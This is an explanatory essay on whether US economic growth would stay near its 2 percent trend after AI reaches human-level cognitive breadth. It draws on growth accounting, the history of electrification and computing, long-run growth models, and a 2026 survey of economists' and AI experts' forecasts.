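# Would economic growth after human-level AI resemble past decades?

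## What the question asks and how growth is measured

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) puts growth in US output per person at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. This rate is usually called trend growth. Total output grows somewhat faster because the population grows too.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to this rate once AI can do most human cognitive tasks about as cheaply and reliably as people. This stage, called human-level cognitive breadth, includes writing, programming, analysis and planning, but not the manual parts of work such as bricklaying and nursing. The claim under test is that growth would stay close to its past rate even then, because the supply of factories, power and specialised chips expands slowly.

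### The rival claims

Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers.

Some forecasts near the bottom of the range amount to trend growth. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise US productivity by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years. Models from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) add about half a percentage point a year. These numbers support the claim that growth would stay on trend after human-level AI less than they seem to. Acemoglu assumes that AI will handle "easy" tasks, which have clear measures of success, and will contribute little to "hard" ones such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class, so it affects only about 5 percent of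 output. His forecast describes an economy in which AI has not reached human-level cognitive breadth, and it does not estimate growth after that point.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) regard a moderate rise, to 4 to 5 percent a year, as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They describe the uncertainty as enormous and decline to call the number a forecast. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 points to annual productivity growth, which, added to the 2 percent trend, gives a slightly lower figure of 3.5 percent.

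Explosive growth means that world output grows by about 30 percent a year or more, ten times the recent rate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, has said that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a figure of 10 to 15 percent, which falls between the moderate and explosive claims, though many writers use "explosive" loosely enough to include it.

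Some of the disagreement is about dates. Moll and Imas confine their argument to the next 10 to 15 years and leave open what happens by 2080 or 2100. A person could agree with them about the 2030s and still expect explosive growth two decades later, after robots had caught up. But the trend claim is about growth after technology reaches a certain stage, whenever that happens.

### What the statistics count

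Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a given period. Statisticians leave out goods that firms use up in making other goods, to avoid counting them twice. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. To make this adjustment, statisticians have to judge how far prices have fallen for products whose quality keeps changing, such as software. Output per person is real GDP divided by the population. Neither figure fully measures welfare, and Moll and Imas warn that GDP may miss part of the benefit people get from AI.

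Productivity is output relative to the inputs used to produce it. The simplest measure is labour productivity, or output per hour of labour, as defined in the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. Labour productivity rises when people use better methods or have more capital, meaning the machines, buildings, software and other equipment produced to make other goods.

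Total factor productivity (TFP) separates these two causes. It is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the calculation for US private business outside farming in 2025:

- Output grew 2.6 percent.
- Capital input grew 2.7 percent, and labour input, which counts both hours and the make-up of the workforce, grew 1.1 percent. Combined, the two grew 1.7 percent.
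- The remainder, after rounding, was TFP growth of 0.8 percent.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is a residual, so it reflects more than invention. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series for TFP lists efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources alongside technological change.

The combined figure is a weighted average, and the published numbers imply a weight of roughly three-eighths on capital and five-eighths on labour. If capital had grown by 10 percent in 2025 and nothing else had changed, output would have grown by only about 5 percent, because the extra machines would have had hardly any extra people to work with. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. If machines could also do people's work, the weight on capital would move towards one, and doubling the machines would come close to doubling output. Moll and Imas doubt that growth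 will explode, but they accept that a modified version of the standard textbook model produces a growth explosion with innocuous-looking parameter values, and that growth theory doesn't rule one out.

People also use "growth" in a third sense, to mean the improvement of a single technology. A technology can improve dramatically without much growth in the other two senses. Jones points out that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. When an AI system's test scores double in a year, or the price of running it falls by nine-tenths, the economy has not grown by a comparable amount.

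Even careful writers sometimes confuse these measures. The AI Frontiers commentary compares Acemoglu's 0.71 percent with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek that reach 18 percent, and calls the difference 25-fold. But Acemoglu's number is a ten-year total for productivity, and Korinek's is a yearly rate for GDP. Spread over ten years, Acemoglu's gain is about 0.07 percent a year, which makes the difference more than 200-fold.

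Whether better technology raises total output depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another in production. If the elasticity is above one, firms use so much more of an input when it gets cheaper that its share of their spending rises, and that input can sustain growth more or less alone. If the elasticity is below one, every input is essential. The cheaper input takes a shrinking share of spending, and output increasingly depends on the inputs that remain scarce.

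If a researcher spends half their hours on calculation and half on deciding what to calculate, and neither task can substitute for the other, making calculation instantaneous doubles the number of projects they can finish. Further improvements in computing speed add nothing. Jones calls the slow part of such a job a weak link, meaning an essential task that improves slowly and so limits the total, however fast the other tasks improve. He thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, but expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Bottleneck is a broader term for any input, task or rule that expands too slowly for output to keep up with AI capability.

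### The arithmetic of growth rates

Growth compounds, so a small difference in the growth rate leads to a very large difference in output over time. Output that grows at an annual rate *g* for *n* years reaches (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its starting level.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Output after 30 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
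| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | about 7 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | about 2.6 | 51 | about 2,600 |

Moll and Imas recommend reading such a table from right to left, first asking how much richer a country could plausibly be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. They suspect that most people would arrive at much lower rates this way than when asked for a rate directly. Becoming twice as rich by 2041 sounds like a lot, but it requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. The exercise is a useful check on intuition, but it is hardly evidence, because intuitions formed on past experience might fail in an economy that does not need human labour.

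If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same level of output. If growth stayed at 2 percent a year for the first five years, doubling output by year 15 would require growth of about 6 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise would require about 25 percent.

Growth can also speed up for a time without changing its long-run rate, which economists call a level effect. Suppose AI makes every worker 20 percent more productive, and firms take ten years to adopt it. Growth rises from 2 percent to about 3.9 percent for those ten years, then returns to 2 percent. People remain 20 percent richer than they would have been without AI, but their incomes grow no faster than before. If every firm adopted the same AI within one year, growth that year would be 22 percent. A burst of fast growth is therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, and the measured rate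 can depend as much on the speed of adoption as on the size of the gain.

### Capability, use and physical work

The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming capable and its spreading widely enough to show up in economic output. The AI Frontiers commentary gives the example of radiology, where it says AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to deal with device regulation, malpractice liability, insurance codes and state credentialing boards. Other forecasters expect companies to overcome such obstacles because it would be profitable, and AI could also speed up the paperwork.

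Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they still expect single-digit economic growth. A new test result showing that AI is more capable would therefore not rebut their argument.

Cognitive automation also differs from full automation, in which machines do the physical tasks as well and production needs no human labour. Jones assigns the cognitive tasks to AI and the physical ones to AI combined with advanced robots. An economy with only cognitive automation would have abundant software to do the work of engineers, lawyers and managers, but would still need people to lay cables and lift patients. The case for explosive growth is most direct under full automation, where labour no longer limits production. Under cognitive automation alone, it needs an extra assumption, such as that AI systems doing research will quickly invent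 capable robots. Two people who say "human-level AI" may have different stages in mind, and their growth forecasts would then differ for that reason alone.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

AI has advanced much further on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Systems pass the US medical licensing and bar exams, and Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluid flow, as a sign of rapid progress. In May the AI Frontiers commentary noted that AI-driven robots still struggled to fold laundry and wash dishes, and that many businesses hesitated to extend AI across their operations, which suggests they doubted its reliability in ordinary work. Official US figures show a healthy economy and no break with the past. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according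 to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Before GDP was revised upward, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter and stood 2.1 percent above its level a year earlier.

The 4.3 percent figure is easy to overread. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, and the actual rise over the three months was 1.1 percent, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4 percent, and much of the revision came from new data on software prices. Quarterly rates also vary widely. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put growth at 4.4 percent in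 the third quarter of 2025 and 0.5 percent in the fourth. Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026) gives 2.5 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Growth over the latest four quarters was about 2.4 percent.

Productivity data provide slightly more support for the expectation of a rise. Labour productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But the recent period began three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot explain all of the improvement. TFP growth, which should reflect any general gain in efficiency from AI, slowed from 1.6 percent in 2023 to 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. These figures are not evidence against explosive growth later, because those who predict it base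 their forecasts on AI capabilities and levels of use that the economy has not reached.

Moll and Imas list scarce physical inputs among the things that could hold growth down even as AI improves. The trend claim depends mainly on three of these inputs. Factories would have to build the robots and machinery for physical work, power stations and grids would have to supply the electricity, and chip plants would have to make the specialised processors that AI runs on.

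## Electricity and computers, which left growth near its trend

The simplest argument for trend growth after human-level AI comes from history. Jones points out that since 1880 Americans have adopted electric power, the car, the computer, the internet and the smartphone, while income per person has kept to its trend of about 2 percent growth a year. If AI is another technology like these, growth should stay near that rate.

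Even steady growth of 2 percent a year raises incomes almost twentyfold in 150 years. Growth might have slowed without electricity and computers, so the steady rate doesn't mean that they contributed nothing. Jones suggests that AI could be the latest idea to keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer, a view he calls pessimistic but possible.

The long-run average also covers periods with very different productivity growth. David (2000) estimates in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that US total factor productivity grew about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 and 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. Two decades of growth somewhat above or below trend after human-level AI would therefore have precedent.

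### Why factories took forty years to electrify

Thomas Edison opened generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors first drove factory machinery about two years later. Electricity spread slowly. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reported that in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Steam engines still provided about 80 percent. By 1929, some 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, the electric share had reached 78 percent (Devine 1983).

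The delay was due in large part to how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Owners who switched to electricity usually began by replacing the engine with a motor and keeping the shafts and belts. A later arrangement, called group drive, used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft that served a group of machines. It still relied on belts and left the factory's layout largely unchanged.

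The large gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Owners no longer had to arrange machines around a shaft, so they could build lighter, single-storey factories and reorganise how materials moved through them. But new factories were expensive, and Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's explanation that replacing "still serviceable" plants did not pay. Architects and electrical engineers also had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, and it took years for enough of them to gain that experience.

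Power prices mattered as well. The real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. TFP in manufacturing surged between 1919 and 1929, once motors supplied more than half of factory power. David notes that simple algebra predicts this timing. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, so both the share of production using a new method and the resulting cost savings grow fastest around the halfway mark.

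Other technologies took a similar time, and some had odd effects in the meantime. According to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, railways at first increased the number of horses in the US because passengers and freight still had to get from the station to the farm or house.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David answered that it was too early to see the effect. Computers supplied 0.56 percent of the services that US businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. In the late 1980s computers had spread about as far through American business as electricity had through American factories at the start of the century. Many firms also made their new personal computers work like the terminals of the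 mainframes they already had, much as factory owners had used group drive.

Economists say that measured productivity usually follows a J-curve after such a technology arrives, dipping or growing unusually slowly before it rises. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around a new technology. Statisticians count the five employees' hours as an input but do not count most of what they produce, because the firm does not sell the redesigned procedures. Measured productivity falls by 5 percent. Once the new procedures are in use, output rises with no matching rise in measured inputs, so the statistics overstate the improvement. Some of the early loss is real, because firms also spend money on experiments that fail.

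Labour productivity in US private business grew by about 2.5 percent a year between 1995 and 1998, up from 1.5 percent in the first half of the decade, and annual TFP growth rose by about 0.65 percentage points. These gains were substantial by ordinary standards but tiny compared with explosive growth. Between 2007 and 2019, labour productivity growth had fallen back to 1.5 percent a year.

The J-curve could explain why TFP growth was weak in 2025, when companies invested heavily in AI. However, productivity would look just as weak if much of that investment had been wasted, so we can't tell from the dip alone whether a rise will follow.

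### Whether AI will spread at the same pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. *Lab vs. Life* summarises their argument as four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms choose to use them, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit the new way of working. Each stage depends on progress in the one before, so faster invention does not make the later stages happen immediately.

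Slow adoption can also hold back invention. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that AI developers have learned what they can from the internet and that AI must now learn from being used. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. Jones also cites self-driving cars, noting that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a driverless-car race in 2005.

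The figures on use at work support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. About 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, according to Narayanan's slides, but they use it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI saves about a quarter of the time in the hours when people use it. Such a gain raises the level of productivity once, so growth would stay higher only if use or the time saved kept rising.

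Radiology is another example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016. Jones reported in May 2026 that the US as a whole also had more radiologists than in 2016, and that their pay had risen.

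However, people have taken up AI far faster than they took up electricity. AI reached 40 percent of American adults less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas electric light had reached 3 percent of homes 18 years after Edison's first stations. AI users already had the computers, phones and internet connections they needed. But hours of use matter more for output than the number of users, and by that measure AI is still at an early stage. Its share of working hours is comparable to the share of factory power that electric motors supplied sometime in the 1890s. Motors then took another twenty to thirty years to pass 50 percent. David would object to using this as a forecast. He warned that the close numerical parallels he found between motors and computers were probably coincidences, and that policy and private decisions would shape the path ahead.

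*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A more specific reason to expect a difference is that AI with human-level cognitive breadth could do much of the redesign itself, including the engineering drawings, the software and the training of staff. Electric motors could do none of this, so factory owners in 1900 had to wait for engineers to learn how to use them. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the picture of AI as a humanlike intelligence, both for today's systems and for the future it predicts, so its forecast is partly about a less capable technology than the one in question here.

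Even with far more capable AI, owners would still be reluctant to scrap working factories, and regulators would still have to approve new ways of doing things. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, finds it entirely plausible that such frictions could slow growth a lot for two or three decades. But he doubts that rules such as occupational licensing could hold it down permanently, because once machines can do every job better than people, some jurisdiction will probably let them. The history of adoption is therefore good evidence that faster growth would be delayed, but much weaker evidence that it would never happen.

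### Why cheap goods count for little in GDP

Slow adoption is only part of the reason that computers left growth near its trend. The other part is the way statisticians calculate real GDP. Its growth rate is an average of the growth rates of all the goods in the economy, weighted by how much people spend on each:

*g* = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*g*ₙ

Here *g*₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good and *s*₁ is its share of total spending. If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, a 1 percent increase in its quantity adds 0.2 percent to the total.

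Computer hardware and software together added only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth from 1987 to 1993, by a similar calculation that David cites from the economist Daniel Sichel. Hardware grew by about 17 percent a year in real terms, but the income it earned was only 0.9 percent of output, so it added about 0.15 points. Software grew by 15 percent a year and earned 0.7 percent of output, so it added about 0.1 points.

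A good's share of spending can also shrink as the good improves. For example, an economy might produce only computing and everything else, with computing growing by 40 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the ratio of spending on computing to other spending halves each time computing doubles relative to everything else.

| Computing relative to everything else | Years passed | Computing's share, starting at 10% | Total growth | Total growth if the share starts at 50% |
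|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 5.8% | 21% |
| 10 | about 7 | 1.1% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| 100 | about 15 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Computing improves as quickly in year 15 as at the start, but total growth is almost back to 2 percent. Computing's actual share of the economy has held up better than this because people kept finding new uses for it. Jones puts information technology at roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of US value added since 1985. That share was still too small for the enormous increase in transistors to have much effect on GDP.

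The last column shows why AI might differ from computers, at least for a time. Labour has a weight of about five-eighths in the US productivity accounts, and much of it is cognitive. If AI made most cognitive work abundant, the improvement would start with a much larger weight than computing ever had. Growth could then be very fast for several years before falling back towards the growth rate of the tasks that AI had not improved.

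### GDP growth and living conditions

Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, argues that GDP growth could stay near its trend while living conditions change radically, or depart from its trend while living conditions change little.

His main example begins with an economy that produces only food. Food output grows by 5 percent a year, so GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from food, so as it becomes plentiful they spend a growing share of their money on music. The weight on food shrinks towards zero and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent, even though people have as much food as they would have had without the music. Trammell and Jones, quoted in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, attribute the slowdown to Baumol's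 cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards goods whose productivity grows slowly.

If the quartets later disappear, measured GDP falls again. The economy then has the same food it would have had without them, but its measured GDP is lower than if they had never existed. Real GDP therefore depends on the path an economy takes as well as on what it ends up producing. Better data collection would not fix this. Real GDP would avoid the problem for every path of technology only if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same proportions whether they were rich or poor.

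Conversely, if AI produced far more of the goods that already exist but few new ones, GDP might grow very quickly while people gained less than they would have from a wider variety. A government could even raise measured growth by banning services whose productivity grows slowly, such as string quartet performances.

GDP is still a good guide for many purposes. Countries with a higher GDP are nearly always better to live in, and later decades are nearly always better than earlier ones. Trammell claims only that these correlations are little help in judging which of two possible futures is better.

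In Trammell's argument, new goods slow GDP growth only if their supply grows slowly. If robots could play in quartets, the supply of music might grow as fast as the supply of food. Trammell calls the standard argument for explosive growth under full automation powerful. He notes that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and takes this as a low estimate of how fast machines might eventually reproduce. In his central case, which assumes everything is automated, growth therefore peaks at one to ten million times today's rate.

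He holds this view very tentatively. Even with full automation, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate. He also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or contact with other people, permanently limits GDP before growth rises tenfold. Combining the two, he puts the chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate at about one-half.

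GDP could therefore grow at an ordinary rate even while factories, power supply and chip production grew explosively, if spending moved to things that remained scarce. Trammell says it would be absurd to describe that outcome as bottlenecks preventing AI from having radical effects.

### Growth over ten thousand years

A longer history suggests that growth can speed up greatly. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, compares the 150 years of steady growth with the ten thousand years before them. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Simply extending this pattern would give annual growth of 30 percent within a few decades.

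The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in 1993. A larger population has more inventors, and better technology allows the land to feed more people. If technology improves at a rate proportional to the population *P*, and the population grows in step with technology, then

d*P*/d*t* = *kP*²

where *k* is a constant. When the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the one after that 25, and the whole infinite series is over within 200 years. A curve of this kind reaches infinity on a definite date. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a similar curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and it reaches infinity by 2047.

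The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long eras of steady growth, based on foraging, farming and industry, with growth much faster in each era than in the last. On his account, 150 years of growth at a constant rate is normal for the middle of an era and is little help in predicting when the next one will begin.

There are good reasons to distrust these curves. Nobody collected GDP statistics in the first century, and most long-run figures are based on estimates by one economist, Angus Maddison, according to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don’t Know How Good We Have It*. Studies that find the same acceleration may therefore share the same errors. Population also seems to have grown faster in the last few millennia BCE than a single smooth curve allows.

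Forecasters have extrapolated this way before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict in 1909 that the pace of technological progress would approach infinity by 2025. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that world population was on course to become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth stopped following their curve within about two decades.

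Output can't become infinite, so any such curve must fail at some point, but the equation does not show whether it fails before or after growth reaches 30 percent. Roodman does not treat the date as a forecast. Writing for Open Philanthropy, he concludes that any system that grows faster as it gets larger is inherently unstable, and that the future could bring an explosion, a collapse or, more likely, some mixture of the two.

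Davidson relies more on the mechanism behind growth than on the growth curve. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families in the leading economies began to have fewer children, so rising output no longer produced a larger population. Growth then settled at a roughly constant rate, because the number of researchers kept rising while new ideas became harder to find.

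AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. If AI systems replaced people in both producing goods and doing research, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output further. On this view, electricity and computers are poor precedents for AI, because they made workers more productive but nobody could use the extra output to make more workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find across the models they review that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines.

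The explanation fits the timing well, since growth stopped accelerating soon after birth rates fell. But the loop broke only once, and other explanations also fit that event. Trammell tentatively guesses that growth became steady when people turned from supporting ever larger populations to inventing new kinds of goods, because each good gets less weight in GDP as it becomes abundant. If he is right, AI workers could restore the loop without making measured growth accelerate.

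Davidson's loop also needs AI that can replace labour very effectively throughout the economy. AI that did only cognitive tasks would close only part of the loop. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He favours the steady trend for the near future, because it rests on recent and reliable data, and gives the long acceleration more weight as the horizon lengthens.

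Davidson's account also gives little reason to expect growth to stay at 2 percent by default if AI disappoints. Steady growth over the past century required a growing number of researchers. That number will probably rise more slowly as population growth slows, and Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible.

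## What economists and AI company staff forecast in 2026

Davidson's conclusions are one researcher's judgment of the evidence. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked several hundred people how fast the US economy would grow if AI overtook humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected it to grow 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, which would be fast for a rich country but far below explosive growth.

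### Who took part

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and most ranked in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Most results combine the company employees and policy researchers into one group of 52 "AI experts".

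Karger and colleagues invited economists who had published on AI or growth, had spoken at conferences on AI and the economy, or worked at one of the top 100 economics institutions. They also invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of these are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their responses by years of experience and continent to match the invitation list. The weighting made the economists' growth forecasts slightly more conservative. The researchers did not reweight the other groups.

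Such weights cannot correct for differences in people's views on AI. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (about 3 percent) finished the survey, compared with 38 of 54 superforecasters. In Bayesian Investor's blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part points out that only 30 of the 2,209 AI industry staff on a list responded. He wonders whether the employees willing to take time off work for the survey were those who had seen the least impact from AI. He offers no evidence for this, but with so few responses, the AI experts' median is a poor guide to what AI companies' employees believe.

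### The three scenarios

Participants considered three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
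- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days and outperform every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerical worker. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The rapid scenario therefore includes human-level cognitive breadth and much of what full automation would require. Participants were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay its use.

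On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent, and the public gave it 18.1 percent. Participants were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would judge closest to reality. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presents a related survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. A critic in the discussion of that paper objected to treating predictions of a panel's judgement as plain probabilities, and the organisers changed their wording. The objection applies less to the growth forecasts for each scenario, because participants were asked to take the scenario as given.

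### The growth forecasts

Participants forecast average annual growth in real US GDP over two five-year periods. With no scenario specified, every group's median forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.4 or 2.5 percent, close to the recent rate. The table gives the later forecasts and those for the rapid scenario.

| Group | No scenario, 2045–2049 | Rapid, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2045–2049 | Median 10th and 90th percentiles, rapid, 2045–2049 | Chance of more than 10%, rapid, 2045–2049 |
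|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% and 7.0% | about 5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% and 7.0% | about 6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% and 7.1% | about 7% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% and 9.3% | about 10% |

These forecasts are for total output, so they are not directly comparable with the trend of 2 percent a year in output per person. Total US output grew by about 4.1 percent a year between 1951 and 1973, but the population was growing faster then than it is now. The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent could therefore mean faster growth per person than in the post-war boom. Growth at that rate would also make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than the economists forecast when no scenario was specified. Even the most cautious group expects very capable AI to raise growth above its trend, but no group's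 median forecast is close to 30 percent.

The last column needs more caution than the medians because it comes from a chart that combines the participants' probability distributions and groups all growth above 10 percent at a single point. Forecasts of 11 percent and 32 percent therefore look the same. Karger and colleagues used this cap to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating their measure of spread.

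The survey also had no good way to record a small chance of explosive growth. For this kind of scenario forecast, participants gave only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Someone who thought there was a 5 percent chance of 30 percent growth could have given the same three numbers as someone who thought it impossible. The researchers estimated the rest of each distribution with a normal curve, which gives very little probability to extreme values. A normal curve fitted to the median economist's answers of 1, 3.5 and 7 percent gives growth above 10 percent a probability of less than 1 percent, and 30 percent growth practically none. Most of the economists' combined 5 percent must therefore come from a minority with much higher forecasts.

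### What the disagreement is about

Forecasters can disagree about future growth because they expect different AI or because they expect the same AI to have different economic effects. Suppose two forecasters both expect 2 percent growth with ordinary AI and 8 percent with very capable AI. If one gives very capable AI a 10 percent chance and the other a 40 percent chance, their average forecasts are 2.6 and 4.4 percent, and the difference comes only from their views on how capable AI will become. They could instead both give very capable AI a 14 percent chance and disagree only about its economic effects, with one expecting it to bring 3 percent growth and the other 10 percent.

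Karger and colleagues separate the two with a variance decomposition. If *Y* is growth and *S* is the scenario, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

The first term is the average spread of growth outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread of average growth between scenarios. They then divide each term into the uncertainty that individual forecasters express and the disagreement between forecasters. To do this they merge the slow and moderate scenarios. For the economists' forecasts of 2045–2049, the shares are:

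| | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 75.3% | 19.4% |
| Which scenario occurs | 5.0% | 0.3% |

About four-fifths of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Almost all the rest comes from disagreement about how much the economy would grow at a given level of AI, and very little from disagreement about which level AI will reach. Similarly, for 2025–2029, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1 percent of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 0.3 percent.

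This conclusion contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, whom Karger and colleagues quote as writing that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". In Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the published estimates range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year, from Acemoglu, to 30 points, from a model by Epoch AI. Most estimates from banks, international bodies and academic economists are below 3 points. (The high figures of 18 and 30 are the models' total growth rates, although Cunningham lists them as additions.)

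The assumptions behind these numbers support Cunningham. Goldman Sachs left out robots and physical work done outdoors. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of the tasks exposed to AI. Anton Korinek co-wrote two of the estimates, which range from an ordinary boom to near-explosive growth depending on the AI assumed. In a 2023 paper, AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and speeds up innovation somewhat, which by Cunningham's reckoning adds 2.8 points a year to growth. In a 2024 paper, machines can do all work within 20 years, and growth reaches 18 percent.

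However, the high estimates are an imperfect guide to what AI insiders believe. Korinek is an academic, and Epoch AI is a research institute. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch's model, told readers that he did not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent is a better example of an insider's view, and it is two to three times the AI experts' median in the rapid scenario.

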